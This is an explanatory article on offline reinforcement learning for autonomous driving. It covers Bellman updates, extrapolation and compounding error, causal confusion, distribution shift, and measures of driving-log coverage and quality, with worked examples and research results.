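# Data quality, poisoning and distribution shift in offline reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

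## What it means to train a driving policy from logs

Offline reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a fixed collection of recorded experience. In autonomous driving, this experience comes from driving logs, which record sequences of traffic situations and what the vehicle did in each. The program uses the logs to estimate which actions led to good results later, and from those estimates it forms a rule for driving. During training it never tries an action of its own, either on the road or in a simulator.

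Reinforcement learning ordinarily works by trial and error, which would endanger other people if a car learned this way on a public road. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give this danger and the cost of collecting new data as the main reasons to learn from existing records. The drawback is that the program cannot try an action to see what happens, so if the logs omit a situation or describe it wrongly, nothing in training will correct the mistake.

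### A car closing on a slower vehicle

A car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a motorway, 40 metres behind a lorry doing 20 metres per second. If neither driver changes speed or lane, the car will reach the lorry in eight seconds.

The state is the description of the situation at one instant. For following another vehicle it can be short: the car's own speed, the difference in speed and the gap are often enough, according to Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. The action is what the car does next, here an acceleration or a braking rate. The reward is a number that scores a single step, perhaps slightly positive for steady progress and strongly negative for a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

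return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action. The behaviour policy is the driver or drivers, human or machine, whose actions the log records. Developers may know little about it, since a large fleet's logs mix cautious and impatient drivers. The Q-value is the estimated total future reward of taking an action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. If gentle braking has a higher Q-value than holding speed behind the lorry, a policy trained to maximise reward brakes.

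Nobody can read a Q-value straight off a log, which holds one course of events and then stops. The training program builds the estimate from a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of an action equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of what comes next. As a learning rule, the Bellman update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The learning rate α is a small number that sets how far one example moves the estimate. Each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next step.

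Suppose the Q-value of braking gently behind the lorry is 4.0. The step earns a reward of 0.3, the estimate for the next step is 5.0, γ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. The new total is 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.0 = 5.05, so the Q-value rises from 4.0 to 4.105. When a collision ends the drive, the term for the next state drops out and only the penalty remains. Later updates carry that penalty back, step by step, to the moments when braking could still have prevented the crash.

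In current planners, a second neural network, the critic, estimates the Q-values. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The reward and next state come from the log, but the next action a′ comes from the policy. If the log has no example of such an action, the critic's value for it may be badly wrong, which is called extrapolation error.

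### From a recording to a training tuple

The update needs data that records a state, an action, a reward and the next state together. Raw recordings are rarely in that form. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, a preprint by an independent researcher, documents the conversion in unusual detail. He used about 200,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes with ten snapshots per second.

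The state for each snapshot combines the car's computed speed, acceleration and rate of turn with the 15 nearest road users, nearby lane and crossing points, and the traffic signals. It also includes ten waypoints from the path the recorded driver went on to take. These make the task easier than it looks, because they give the policy a route that a driver has already completed.

Guillen-Perez inferred the actions by running a simulator's vehicle model backwards to find the acceleration and steering angle that would have moved the car from one recorded position to the next. Noise in the positions can produce impossible values, so he clipped accelerations to a range of −10 to 8 metres per second squared. He clipped values instead of deleting them to keep each sequence of 90 steps unbroken.

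For the car behind the lorry, two successive snapshots might give a state (speed 25 m/s, closing speed 5 m/s, gap 40 m), an inferred action (acceleration −1 m/s²) and a next state (speed 24.9 m/s, closing speed 4.9 m/s, gap roughly 39.5 m).

No sensor records the reward, so the developer writes a formula for it and applies it to the log afterwards. Guillen-Perez combined a score for following the route (weight 2) with penalties for danger (weight 5) and discomfort (weight 3), and mapped the total to the range from −1 to 1. The danger penalty is zero at eight seconds from the lorry. It starts when the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds and grows with the square of the shortfall.

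What a policy learns depends on these choices as well as on the logs. With γ at 0.95 and ten steps per second, as in his experiment, a reward eight seconds away counts for less than 2 per cent of its full value, so the policy must learn any early braking mostly from nearer rewards. The size of a penalty matters too. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, trained a camera-based policy at Toyota with three different penalties for crashing or leaving the road or route. In simulated emergencies, the policy collided in 46.2 per cent of runs with a penalty of 5, 28.1 per cent with 10, and 37.2 per cent with 20. The penalty of 20 also cut route completion in ordinary driving from 46.5 to 34.5 per cent.

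An action can span several time steps. In *RAPiD* (2026), a study of fast path planning, the action is a whole future path of positions and headings. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, use a short sequence of controls as one action. Their critic adds up the discounted rewards over the whole sequence before it uses its estimate for the state that follows, which shortens the chain of estimates between an action and its distant results.

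### Copying, practising and learning from the record

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use a log. It trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state, and it needs no rewards. A cloned policy following a lorry brakes roughly as the recorded drivers did, including those who braked late. When small errors add up and carry the policy away from the situations in the log, it also has no measure of consequences to guide its actions.

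A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator can try braking at a hundred different moments behind the same lorry and receive a reward for each attempt. The developer needs a reward formula, a simulator in which vehicles move and respond believably, and enough computing power to run it. Noguchi and Yamamoto chose offline reinforcement learning partly because testing each change to the reward in a photorealistic simulator takes a lot of computation.

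Offline reinforcement learning needs rewards but no simulator during training. It also needs variety in the log, since a program can compare early with late braking only if the log contains some of both. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) explain that it may improve on cloning by favouring the better drivers in a mixed log and by joining good stretches from different drives. If one driver brakes early but then follows jerkily, and another brakes late but then follows smoothly, a policy could learn the early braking from the first and the smooth following from the second. They also warn that good behaviour is hard to tell from lucky behaviour. For example, a tailgater who met no emergency leaves a log that looks efficient.

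Training is offline when the dataset stays fixed, wherever the data came from. Noguchi and Yamamoto generated their dataset by running imperfect driving policies in a simulator, then trained without further access to the simulator. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) instead describes training a policy in a simulator built from human driving data. That training is not offline, even though it depends on human logs. Methods that reuse old experience while still gathering more, called off-policy methods, are not offline either.

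The offline method's advantage over cloning varies widely. Guillen-Perez gave both methods the same data and the same type of network, then tested them in 1,000 unseen simulated scenes. The cloned policy succeeded in 17.3 per cent of scenes and collided in 31.1 per cent. The offline policy succeeded in 54.4 per cent and collided in 4.1 per cent, so most of its failures were due to not reaching its destination.

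Selim and colleagues found much smaller gains from offline reinforcement learning. They used nuPlan, a benchmark that scores planners from 0 to 100 on recorded urban scenes, and their clone already scored around 90 on the general validation set. Across six tests, plain offline reinforcement learning ranged from 1.2 points worse than the clone to 1.9 points better. The two experiments use different scenes and measures, but a likely explanation is that offline training helps most where the clone is weak.

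### Testing with and without a response

Open-loop evaluation runs the policy on recorded situations and compares its output with what the human driver did. The policy's output does not affect its next input. If it brakes too little behind a lorry, the next snapshot still shows the gap that the human driver kept.

In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions determine the situations it meets next, so if it brakes too little, the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks. The other road users may still replay their logged movements, a setup known in benchmarks as non-reactive. In reactive evaluation, the simulated road users also respond to the tested vehicle.

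Sources use these terms differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the replay of recorded traffic "open-loop simulation" and describes it as insufficient because that traffic does not react to what the car does.

Replay can make a policy look worse or better than it is. If a van follows the car in the log and the policy brakes harder than the human did, the replayed van keeps its old speed and hits the car, though a real driver might well have slowed. If a lorry ahead changed lanes because the human driver was closing in, it still moves aside in replay when the policy hangs back, so the policy gets a clear road that its own driving didn't produce.

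Selim and colleagues compared three methods on nuPlan's hard test set: behaviour cloning, plain offline reinforcement learning, and their own version of offline reinforcement learning, which also penalises paths that do not fit the recorded movements of nearby road users. With replayed traffic, the three scored 78.4, 78.8 and 78.3, which is practically a tie. With traffic that reacted to the car, they scored 68.2, 70.1 and 72.9, so testing with replayed traffic alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

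### Narrow, noisy and altered logs

A log is narrow when it leaves out situations or actions that the policy will need. Most motorway drivers keep a reasonable distance, so a log of ordinary traffic may contain almost no full braking from ten metres behind a lorry. Even if every entry is accurate, the critic's estimate of the value of full braking there will then be based on very little data.

A log is noisy when it contains accidental errors. For example, a tracking system might place the lorry eight metres further ahead than it was. The reward formula then overestimates the time to collision and omits the penalty, so a dangerous approach is treated as safe. Collecting more of the same kind of driving data does not fix this if the sensor makes the same error every time.

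Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data. Someone with access to the training files could raise the rewards on drives that close to within a few metres of the vehicle ahead, so that the policy learns to tailgate. Each altered value can look as ordinary as those in a clean log. Unlike random errors, an attacker's changes can target particular records, so a small number of them may have a disproportionate effect on the policy.

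These problems can occur together. If a situation is rare, the logs contain few accurate records of it to outweigh a wrong one, whether the error came from a sensor or an attacker.

### Offline training in driving in late 2026

Researchers are actively using offline reinforcement learning to build experimental planners. In the most direct trial on a vehicle, Selim and colleagues at the truck manufacturer TRATON and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran their policy on a full-scale autonomous truck on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed a lead vehicle, dealt with overtaking traffic and drove curved roads. They present the result as qualitative evidence of feasibility and report no crash rates or comparison runs. Noguchi and Yamamoto report closed-loop results from simulation only, where the version with the best balance of safety and progress still collided in 51.1 per cent of the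 ordinary driving scenes.

Elsewhere in driving research, reinforcement learning mostly comes after imitation learning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), an overview of large driving models, describes imitation on fleet logs followed by reinforcement learning on rare and synthetic situations. *SimWAM* (2026) likewise treats reinforcement learning as a way to refine policies first trained to copy experts. *DriveZero* (2026) uses logs only for starting scenes and destinations, and its policy learns by self-play, without human demonstrations. The system has run on a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded urban road, but a demonstration video does not provide an accident rate.

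Developers with vehicles in public use describe something similar. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* reports that policies trained by practice in its data-driven simulator can steer in driver-assistance products. For driverless taxis, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, and Waymo (2026) reports billions of virtual miles of practice. Policies trained this way depend on the simulator instead of the log. Waabi, another robotaxi developer, claims a realism score of 99.7 per cent on its own paired test, but Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish comparable measurements.

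None of these companies says it trains vehicles for public roads with strictly offline reinforcement learning, though their accounts are too general to rule it out as one ingredient. Waymo comes closest with what it calls its outer learning loop. An automated system flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the revised policy goes through simulation and a safety review before release. Waymo does not specify which training method it uses to produce the new policy from those alternatives.

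## Why a trained policy leaves the data it learned from

The situations in a driving log depend on how the recorded driver steered and braked. Once a trained policy controls the car, its own actions shape the situations it meets, some of which may be unlike any in the log. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations and actions in the log and those the policy meets or chooses. The support of a log is the set of situations and actions it represents well enough to learn from. Outside the support, the policy relies on estimates that have not been tested against recorded outcomes.

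A trained policy can leave the data it learned from in four ways. In extrapolation error, its critic overrates an action that nobody took in the log. In compounding error, small mistakes in copying the driver carry the car step by step away from the recorded situations. In causal confusion, the policy ties its actions to a cue that accompanied the driver's actions but did not cause them. In deployment shift, the roads, weather or traffic differ from those in the log.

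### An action that nobody took

Suppose the gap between the car and the lorry ahead has become short, and every logged driver braked in this situation. The discount factor is 0.9. Braking is worth 10, and the log has enough examples for the critic to estimate that correctly. Accelerating would cause a crash and is truly worth −50, but the log has no examples of it. The critic still produces a value for accelerating, say 12.

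Training moves the policy towards the action with the highest Q-value, so the policy switches from braking to accelerating. The Bellman update then carries the error back to the previous step. If that step earned a reward of 1, its value should be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. But the update uses the Q-value of the action that the policy would choose next, so the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. One step earlier, again with a reward of 1, the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 11.8 = 11.62.

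| Moment | True value if the car later brakes | Critic's estimate | True value if the car later accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the short gap | 10 | 12 | −50 |
| One step earlier | 10 | 11.8 | −44 |
| Two steps earlier | 10 | 11.62 | −38.6 |

The error is only 1.8 against a correct value of 10, but the policy no longer brakes, so the true value one step earlier is now −44 and the critic's estimate is 55.8 too high. The inflated values also make earlier decisions worse. If a safe lane change two steps earlier is worth 9.8, the policy now chooses to stay behind the lorry instead, because the critic values that at 11.62.

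Overestimates do more harm than underestimates because the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a single overrated action may be enough to change its choice, while underrated ones go unused. If the log omits ten possible actions, and the critic's error for each is independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that it overrates at least one is 1,023 in 1,024. There are often far more than ten actions to choose from. Noguchi and Yamamoto's policy picks from 4,096 candidate paths at each step, and each record in their dataset gives the outcome of only one.

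Levine and colleagues point out that during training the critic evaluates only situations that are in the log, so only the action that the policy would take there is unfamiliar. The policy encounters unfamiliar situations later, when it drives.

The training error does not reveal these overestimates. In the example, 11.8 equals 1 + 0.9 × 12 exactly, so the two sides of the Bellman equation agree although both are wrong. Comparing estimates with the highest possible return can detect only the overestimates that exceed it. If no step can earn more than 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an estimate of 12 must be wrong. Guillen-Perez's rewards also have a maximum of 1, but his discount factor is 0.95, so the limit is 20.

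In Noguchi and Yamamoto's experiments, the policy performed much worse when nothing kept it near familiar actions. Their training objective normally includes a term that pulls the policy towards paths interpolated from expert drives. With a small weight of 0.1 on that term, the policy collided in 29.9 per cent of simulated emergencies and completed 52.8 per cent of the route in ordinary driving. Without the term, it collided in 87.3 per cent and completed 21.6 per cent. The same network trained by imitation, the kind of model from which offline training started, collided in 65.9 per cent and completed 34.1 per cent. Offline training without the term therefore seems to have made the policy worse than it was at the start.

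Noguchi and Yamamoto attribute the collisions that occur without the imitation term to the policy choosing unfamiliar actions with overestimated values. This is plausible, but removing the term also removes the policy's guidance to drive like an expert. Collision rates alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Why more training on the same log does not help

In online reinforcement learning, the policy would soon accelerate towards the lorry in the simulator and crash, and the update would use that observed outcome. With a learning rate of 0.1, one crash lowers the Q-value of accelerating from 12 to 12 + 0.1 × (−50 − 12) = 5.8. Braking, with a Q-value of 10, is then the better choice again, and later updates bring the values of earlier moments back towards 10.

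Offline, correcting the value of accelerating from that gap would require a record of someone doing it, and the log has none. More passes over the log only repeat updates that use the same wrong value. In a neural network, updates on other records may shift that value, but not in response to the crash that accelerating leads to. More logs from the same kind of driver don't help either, because those drivers also braked.

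Correcting a policy through online training can make it worse. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained a policy offline for a simulated running robot, then continued training it online. When the updates used only the new experience, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. The robot had encountered situations and taken actions for which its critic's value estimates were unreliable, and updates based on those estimates damaged a policy that had been working.

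### Copying errors that add up

Behavioural cloning has no critic, so inflated Q-values cannot affect it, but a cloned policy can still leave the data. Suppose it brakes slightly late behind a lorry. The gap is now a little shorter than the recorded drivers usually allowed. Because the policy was trained on fewer examples of gaps that short, its next action is likely to be a little worse, which shortens the gap again.

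Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting extra cost has a bound that grows with the square of the horizon, which is the number of steps in a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the expected total cost of the cloned policy over T steps, and J(π*) is the expert's. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the clone does not recover for the rest of the run, which adds a cost of up to T.

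The bound assumes that the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, and that the error rate holds for the expert's situations in general, not just for the training examples. It also assumes that every action either matches the expert's or doesn't. Two continuous braking rates almost never match exactly, so a developer would have to group them into bands or use a loss that is never smaller than the mismatch rate.

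A nine-second scenario with ten steps per second has 90 steps, so the extra cost is at most 8,100ε. If the clone departs from the driver's action once in a thousand steps, this bound is 8.1 out of a possible total of 90. At one in a hundred, it is 81. Above one in 90, or about 1.1 per cent, the bound exceeds the maximum possible cost and is therefore uninformative. Doubling the length of the run at the same error rate quadruples the bound. These figures measure cost rather than the number of crashes. If each step spent too close to the lorry costs 1, a cost of 8.1 could mean about eight such steps.

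Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems a cloned policy's shortfall does grow with the square of the run's length. This is the worst case, and in tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

The harm from a policy's mistakes depends largely on whether the car can recover from them. A car can correct a ten-centimetre drift within its lane in a second, but it can't recover from missing the last safe moment to brake. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate. This bound grows only in proportion to the horizon when u stays small. With u at 3 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.27 over 90 steps.

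However, ε must now describe the clone's errors in the situations that the clone itself reaches, and a fixed log does not contain those situations. Someone would have to collect new data by running the policy and asking an expert what to do at each point.

Offline reinforcement learning is vulnerable to the same drift. Its policy can improve on the recorded drivers only by acting differently from them, which changes the situations it encounters.

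Noguchi and Yamamoto recently ran four published imitation-trained planners (UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and VADv2) in closed-loop tests of ordinary driving scenes, and the planners collided in 61.3 to 81.8 per cent of the scenes. Compounding error probably accounts for part of this, but the planners also worked from computer-rendered images, and the count includes collisions with road boundaries and barriers.

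### Cues that accompany braking

A policy can have a low error rate on recorded data even if it has learned something useless. Suppose that in a 90-step recording the driver holds speed for 59 steps and then brakes for 31. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at step 60, an error rate of one in 90. But when the policy drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so it starts by holding speed and never brakes.

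Causal confusion occurs when a policy learns a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the standard example, in which the policy's camera images include the dashboard. The brake indicator lights up when the driver brakes, and the driver usually keeps braking for the next few steps, so a cloned policy may learn to brake whenever the light is on. In the log, a hazard caused both the braking and the light. When the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on will not react to the hazard.

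In a less clear-cut example, Noguchi and Yamamoto treat the brake lights of the car ahead as a spurious cue and the obstacle as the true cause. Human drivers sensibly rely on brake lights too, but a policy that relies on nothing else can fail, for instance when the car ahead has a broken brake light or changes lanes and leaves an obstacle directly in front.

*Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone control, traces the problem back to a finding by de Haan and colleagues that extra information can make an imitation policy worse, because the policy may rely on a misleading part of it. Later work described an "inertia problem" in driving policies that receive their own speed as an input. In most logs, a stationary car is still stationary a tenth of a second later, so the policy may learn to remain stopped after the road has cleared.

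Removing the suspect input does not necessarily solve this. In *Aero-VPA*, the drone's policy copied the last velocity command it had received. Without that command, the policy used the measured velocity, which carries much of the same information. A driving policy without access to its previous action could probably use the car's speed in the same way.

Driving scores may not reveal the problem either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier results in which planners performed competitively with only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions as input. Those planners have no information about other vehicles, so a camera-based planner that scores about as well could be ignoring traffic too. The paper calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes causal confusion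 as a persistent one.

Most of this research concerns imitation. Rewards can help by penalizing a policy that never brakes, but only if the log contains drives in which someone failed to brake. Rewards can also mislead when the recorded state leaves out the hazard. Suppose the log omits pedestrians, and drivers braked mainly when one stepped out. Those moments often earned a danger penalty, while holding speed at other times earned a good score. A critic trained on these records may estimate a lower return for braking than for holding speed.

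### New cities, weather and traffic

A policy that avoids all of these failures on the roads where its logs were recorded may still fail elsewhere. *CityGen* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for driving in unfamiliar cities, lists differences in appearance, road layout and traffic patterns as causes of such failures.

Yasarla and colleagues found that planners' path errors and collision rates both rose substantially in a city the planners had not been trained on (cited in Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*).

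In a closed-loop study, Wang and colleagues trained a policy to imitate Boston drivers and tested it on nine-second scenes in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The policy reached its destination in 42 per cent of them. The researchers then trained it further in a simulator built from Singapore's road map, speed limits and traffic density, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. Its success rate rose to over 90 per cent, and its movements became more like those of local drivers.

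A policy that had practised on the local roads could therefore handle the Singapore scenes. But not all of the gain reflects the effect of the move, because practice by trial and error can also improve a cloned policy in its home city.

Some moves between cities are easier than Boston to Singapore. Wang and colleagues mention work by Wayve, a British developer, in which large models drove without extra training in new cities that resembled the ones in their training data. They write that developers still need local demonstrations for cities with distinctly different traffic.

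Weather can change what the policy sees. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added fog, brightness changes and image noise to recorded scenes, and the planners' errors rose sharply when these disturbances were severe. On average, a method that adjusts the network while the car is driving recovered 36.4 per cent of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0 per cent of the increase in collisions.

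Weather can also change what an action does. A car travelling at 25 metres per second stops in about 45 metres if it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. On packed snow, where it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 156 metres. A critic trained on thousands of accurate examples of braking at a given distance on dry roads may still be wrong about braking at that distance in winter, even though the action is well inside the support of the log.

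Traffic can change even when the place and season stay the same, for example when roadworks make a normally quiet road busy. The policy may cause the change itself, because other drivers respond to what it does. This is called interaction distribution shift.

### Telling the failures apart

All four failures can end with the car hitting the lorry, so the crash alone does not identify the cause. It is useful to test the policy first on unseen recordings from the city where it was trained. If it does well on these but badly on recordings from the new city, deployment shift is the likely explanation. Testing in this order helps because an unfamiliar city can also cause the other failures. For example, a critic trained only on right-hand traffic has to extrapolate more in a city that drives on the left.

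Compounding error and causal confusion are easy to mistake for each other because both can produce low error on recordings and a crash in simulation. The failures usually differ in timing. Compounding error tends to build up gradually, so the policy should drive well again for a while if a developer restarts it from a recorded situation. With causal confusion, the policy relies on a misleading cue and tends to fail whenever the driver would have changed what they were doing, even shortly after a restart.

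Detecting extrapolation error requires a different comparison, because an offline policy is supposed to depart from the recorded actions. The developer can run the policy in simulation and compare its returns with the critic's Q-values. In the lorry example, the critic's estimate one step before the short gap is 11.8, but the return in simulation is −44. The developer can also train a clone on the same log. If the clone drives acceptably and the offline policy does not, the developer can check the critic first. A real policy may show several of these symptoms at once.

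| Failure | On recordings | When driving in simulation | Check that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation error | The policy prefers actions that drivers rarely or never took in that situation | Returns fall far below the critic's Q-values, sometimes from the first seconds | Compare Q-values with achieved returns and with the highest possible return |
| Compounding error | Low error on the home city's unseen recordings | The car starts well and then drifts, and longer runs fail more often | Restart from recorded situations: the policy does well for a short time after each restart |
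| Causal confusion | Low average error, with mistakes bunched where the driver starts to brake, turn or move off | The car carries on with what it was doing and reacts late or not at all | Change only the suspected cue: the action changes although the traffic is the same |
| Deployment shift | Low error at home, high error in the new city or weather | The policy drives well at home and poorly in the new conditions from the start | Run the same policy on recordings from both sets of conditions |

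## Measuring the coverage and quality of driving logs

Extrapolation error and compounding error both begin where the log has little data, and developers can find many of these sparse areas before training starts. To audit the log, they count the different situations and actions it contains, score how well the recorded drivers drove, and compare that driving with what the new policy is likely to do. They may conclude that the log is good enough only for behavior cloning, or that nobody should deploy a policy trained on it.

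### Counting situations and actions

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of how the choice of data affects offline training, proposes a measure of state-action coverage named SACo. It compares the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset with the number in a reference dataset:

SACo = distinct pairs in the log ÷ distinct pairs in the reference dataset

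The log and the reference dataset must describe the same environment, and they must be the same size because a longer log usually contains more distinct state-action pairs. Almost no two driving records match exactly, so the developer sorts similar records into bins and counts the occupied bins. If the log occupies 12,000 bins and the reference occupies 40,000, the log's SACo is 0.30.

This does not mean that the log covers 30 per cent of all driving, because the reference may be narrow and the two sets of occupied bins need not overlap. A log more varied than the reference scores above 1. The study used all the experience a policy gathered while learning online as its reference, assuming that no other dataset would be as varied. For driving, a developer could record everything a policy tries while learning in a simulator, or draw an equally large sample from a more varied fleet.

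SACo counts a bin once, whether it holds one record or a million. Perplexity, a measure derived from entropy, also reflects how evenly the records fill the bins. Suppose half the records in a log fall into one bin, such as steady driving on an empty motorway, and the other half fill the remaining 11,999 bins evenly. The perplexity is about 219, meaning that the log is only as varied as one spread evenly over 219 bins. In the study's small environments, entropy estimates and SACo led to similar conclusions, but routine driving fills so much of a typical log that both are worth computing.

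### Scoring the recorded driving

The same study measures trajectory quality, or TQ, by placing the log's average return on a scale between the worst and best known behaviour:

TQ = (log's average return − worst average) ÷ (best average − worst average)

If the average return is 900 for the log, 100 for the worst known policy and 1,100 for the best, trajectory quality (TQ) is (900 − 100) ÷ (1,100 − 100) = 0.80.

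The study took its worst average from a policy that acts at random. A car that steers at random soon crashes, so on that scale almost any human log would score near the top. If the developer replaces the random policy with a poor but competent driver who averages 800, the TQ of the same log drops to 0.33. TQ figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same end points and reward formula.

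An average return also doesn't show how much the drivers differ. In *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021) compare the best trajectory's return with the average, using (best − average) ÷ average. A log with an average of 900 and a best drive of 1,100 scores 0.22. A log with an average of 500 and the same best drive scores 1.2, so offline training has more room to improve on it. Crash penalties can make returns negative, and the developer then has to shift the scale before calculating the score. The best drive's return may also be due to luck, as when a driver tailgates but no emergency occurs.

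Their other indicator estimates how much the recorded actions vary within the same situation. They train a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of the action in each state, then average the standard deviations over the log. A value near zero is a warning, because if a driver always does the same thing in a given situation, the log has no other actions to compare it with. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020), a practical tutorial, describes such logs as very difficult to improve on.

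Uniform driving provides no alternative actions to compare, even when the logs cover varied roads and weather. Swazinna and colleagues found their indicators useful for choosing between datasets, but they tested them on 28 benchmark datasets from simulated robots and an industrial control problem, none of which involved road driving.

### How the choice of bins changes the answer

Suppose a developer describes car-following with 20 bins for speed, 20 for the gap, 20 for the closing speed and 12 for acceleration. This gives 96,000 possible combinations. Halving the width of every bin gives 1,536,000.

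SACo, the number of bins a log occupies divided by the number a reference dataset occupies, can change greatly with bin width. With extremely fine bins, nearly every record has its own bin, so if the log and the reference each contain a million records, each occupies about a million bins and SACo is close to 1. With a single bin covering all the data, SACo is exactly 1. Differences between datasets appear only at widths in between, so a SACo of 0.30 means little unless the developer also reports the bins.

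The full state has too many combinations of values to bin. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes each of the 16 nearest road users with ten numbers, and even two bins for each of these 160 numbers would give about 10⁴⁸ combinations. The developer therefore has to pick a few features, and that choice limits what the audit can find. Bin width matters too. If all gaps from 0 to 20 metres share a bin, a log with plenty of braking at 18 metres will appear to cover braking at 4 metres. Bins are more useful if the same action would suit every record in them. Repeating the count with finer and coarser bins shows whether the ranking of the logs depends on bin size. Measurement errors can also inflate the count, since one bad position reading may put a record in a bin that no car ever visited.

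Simpler measures of range do worse. Swazinna and colleagues calculated the fraction of the possible state volume that lay between the lowest and highest observed values of each feature, and found no correlation between this fraction and performance. This is probably because one emergency stop can widen the range as much as a thousand similar stops.

Distances can measure coverage without bins. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025), a study of factory scheduling, measures how far each step of a near-optimal solution lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the dataset. It computes these distances in the internal representation of a trained network, so the result depends on that network instead of on bin widths.

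### What the dataset studies found

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested SACo and TQ in two classic control problems, two grid mazes and two simplified arcade games. In each, the researchers built datasets in five ways:

- with random actions
- with an expert policy
- with 80 per cent random and 20 per cent expert data
- with an expert that acted at random a fifth of the time
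- with everything a policy had experienced while learning.

Five repetitions of each gave 150 datasets. The researchers then trained nine methods five times on every dataset, for 6,750 runs.

Deep Q-networks (DQN) and their close variants, which have no mechanism for avoiding unfamiliar actions, needed high state-action coverage (SACo) to perform well. Behavioural cloning worked well only when trajectory quality (TQ) was high, and in those cases it was competitive with the best offline methods. Methods that keep the policy near the recorded actions did well if either measure was high or both were moderate.

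A log of careful human driving probably resembles the expert datasets, with high TQ and low SACo. That would fit the small gains that Selim and colleagues found over a strong clone. However, the dataset study scored each run by its best policy from any point in training, identified by testing in the environment. A developer who has only a log cannot select a policy that way, so the scores are probably better than purely offline training would achieve.

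In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) controlled coverage separately. They compared DQN with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Their six environments were also small, and included mazes and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The policies that generated the data ranged from optimal to deliberately bad, and for some datasets they added records until every state-action pair appeared at least once.

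With near-optimal data, these additions improved DQN substantially but made little difference to CQL. Even with full coverage, both methods did worse as the data moved further from optimal behaviour. When the task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, DQN scored slightly higher with 68 per cent coverage from a fairly good policy (0.97) than with full coverage from uniform data (0.94).

These environments are nearly deterministic, so one example is enough to learn what an action leads to. In traffic, the same braking can end differently depending on the driver behind, so one record per bin is far too few.

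### When coverage matters more than quality

Van Remmerden and colleagues trained one offline method to assign factory jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The training schedules came from simple rules, a genetic algorithm (a search method that combines and varies good solutions) or random choices. They report that the random schedules worked best as training data.

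The random schedules had a SACo of 7.70 and a TQ of 0.58, and the policy trained on them produced schedules that finished on average 10.7 per cent later than the best known solutions. The genetic algorithm's schedules had a SACo of 2.96 and a TQ of 0.89, but the policy trained on them had a larger average gap of 13.1 per cent. Across all the datasets compared, a higher SACo went with a smaller gap (a rank correlation of −0.946), while TQ had no significant correlation with the gap (0.157).

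Part of the random data's SACo comes from its size: 100 schedules per problem, compared with 16 in the reference dataset. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the genetic algorithm's data had 200 schedules per problem and a lower SACo.

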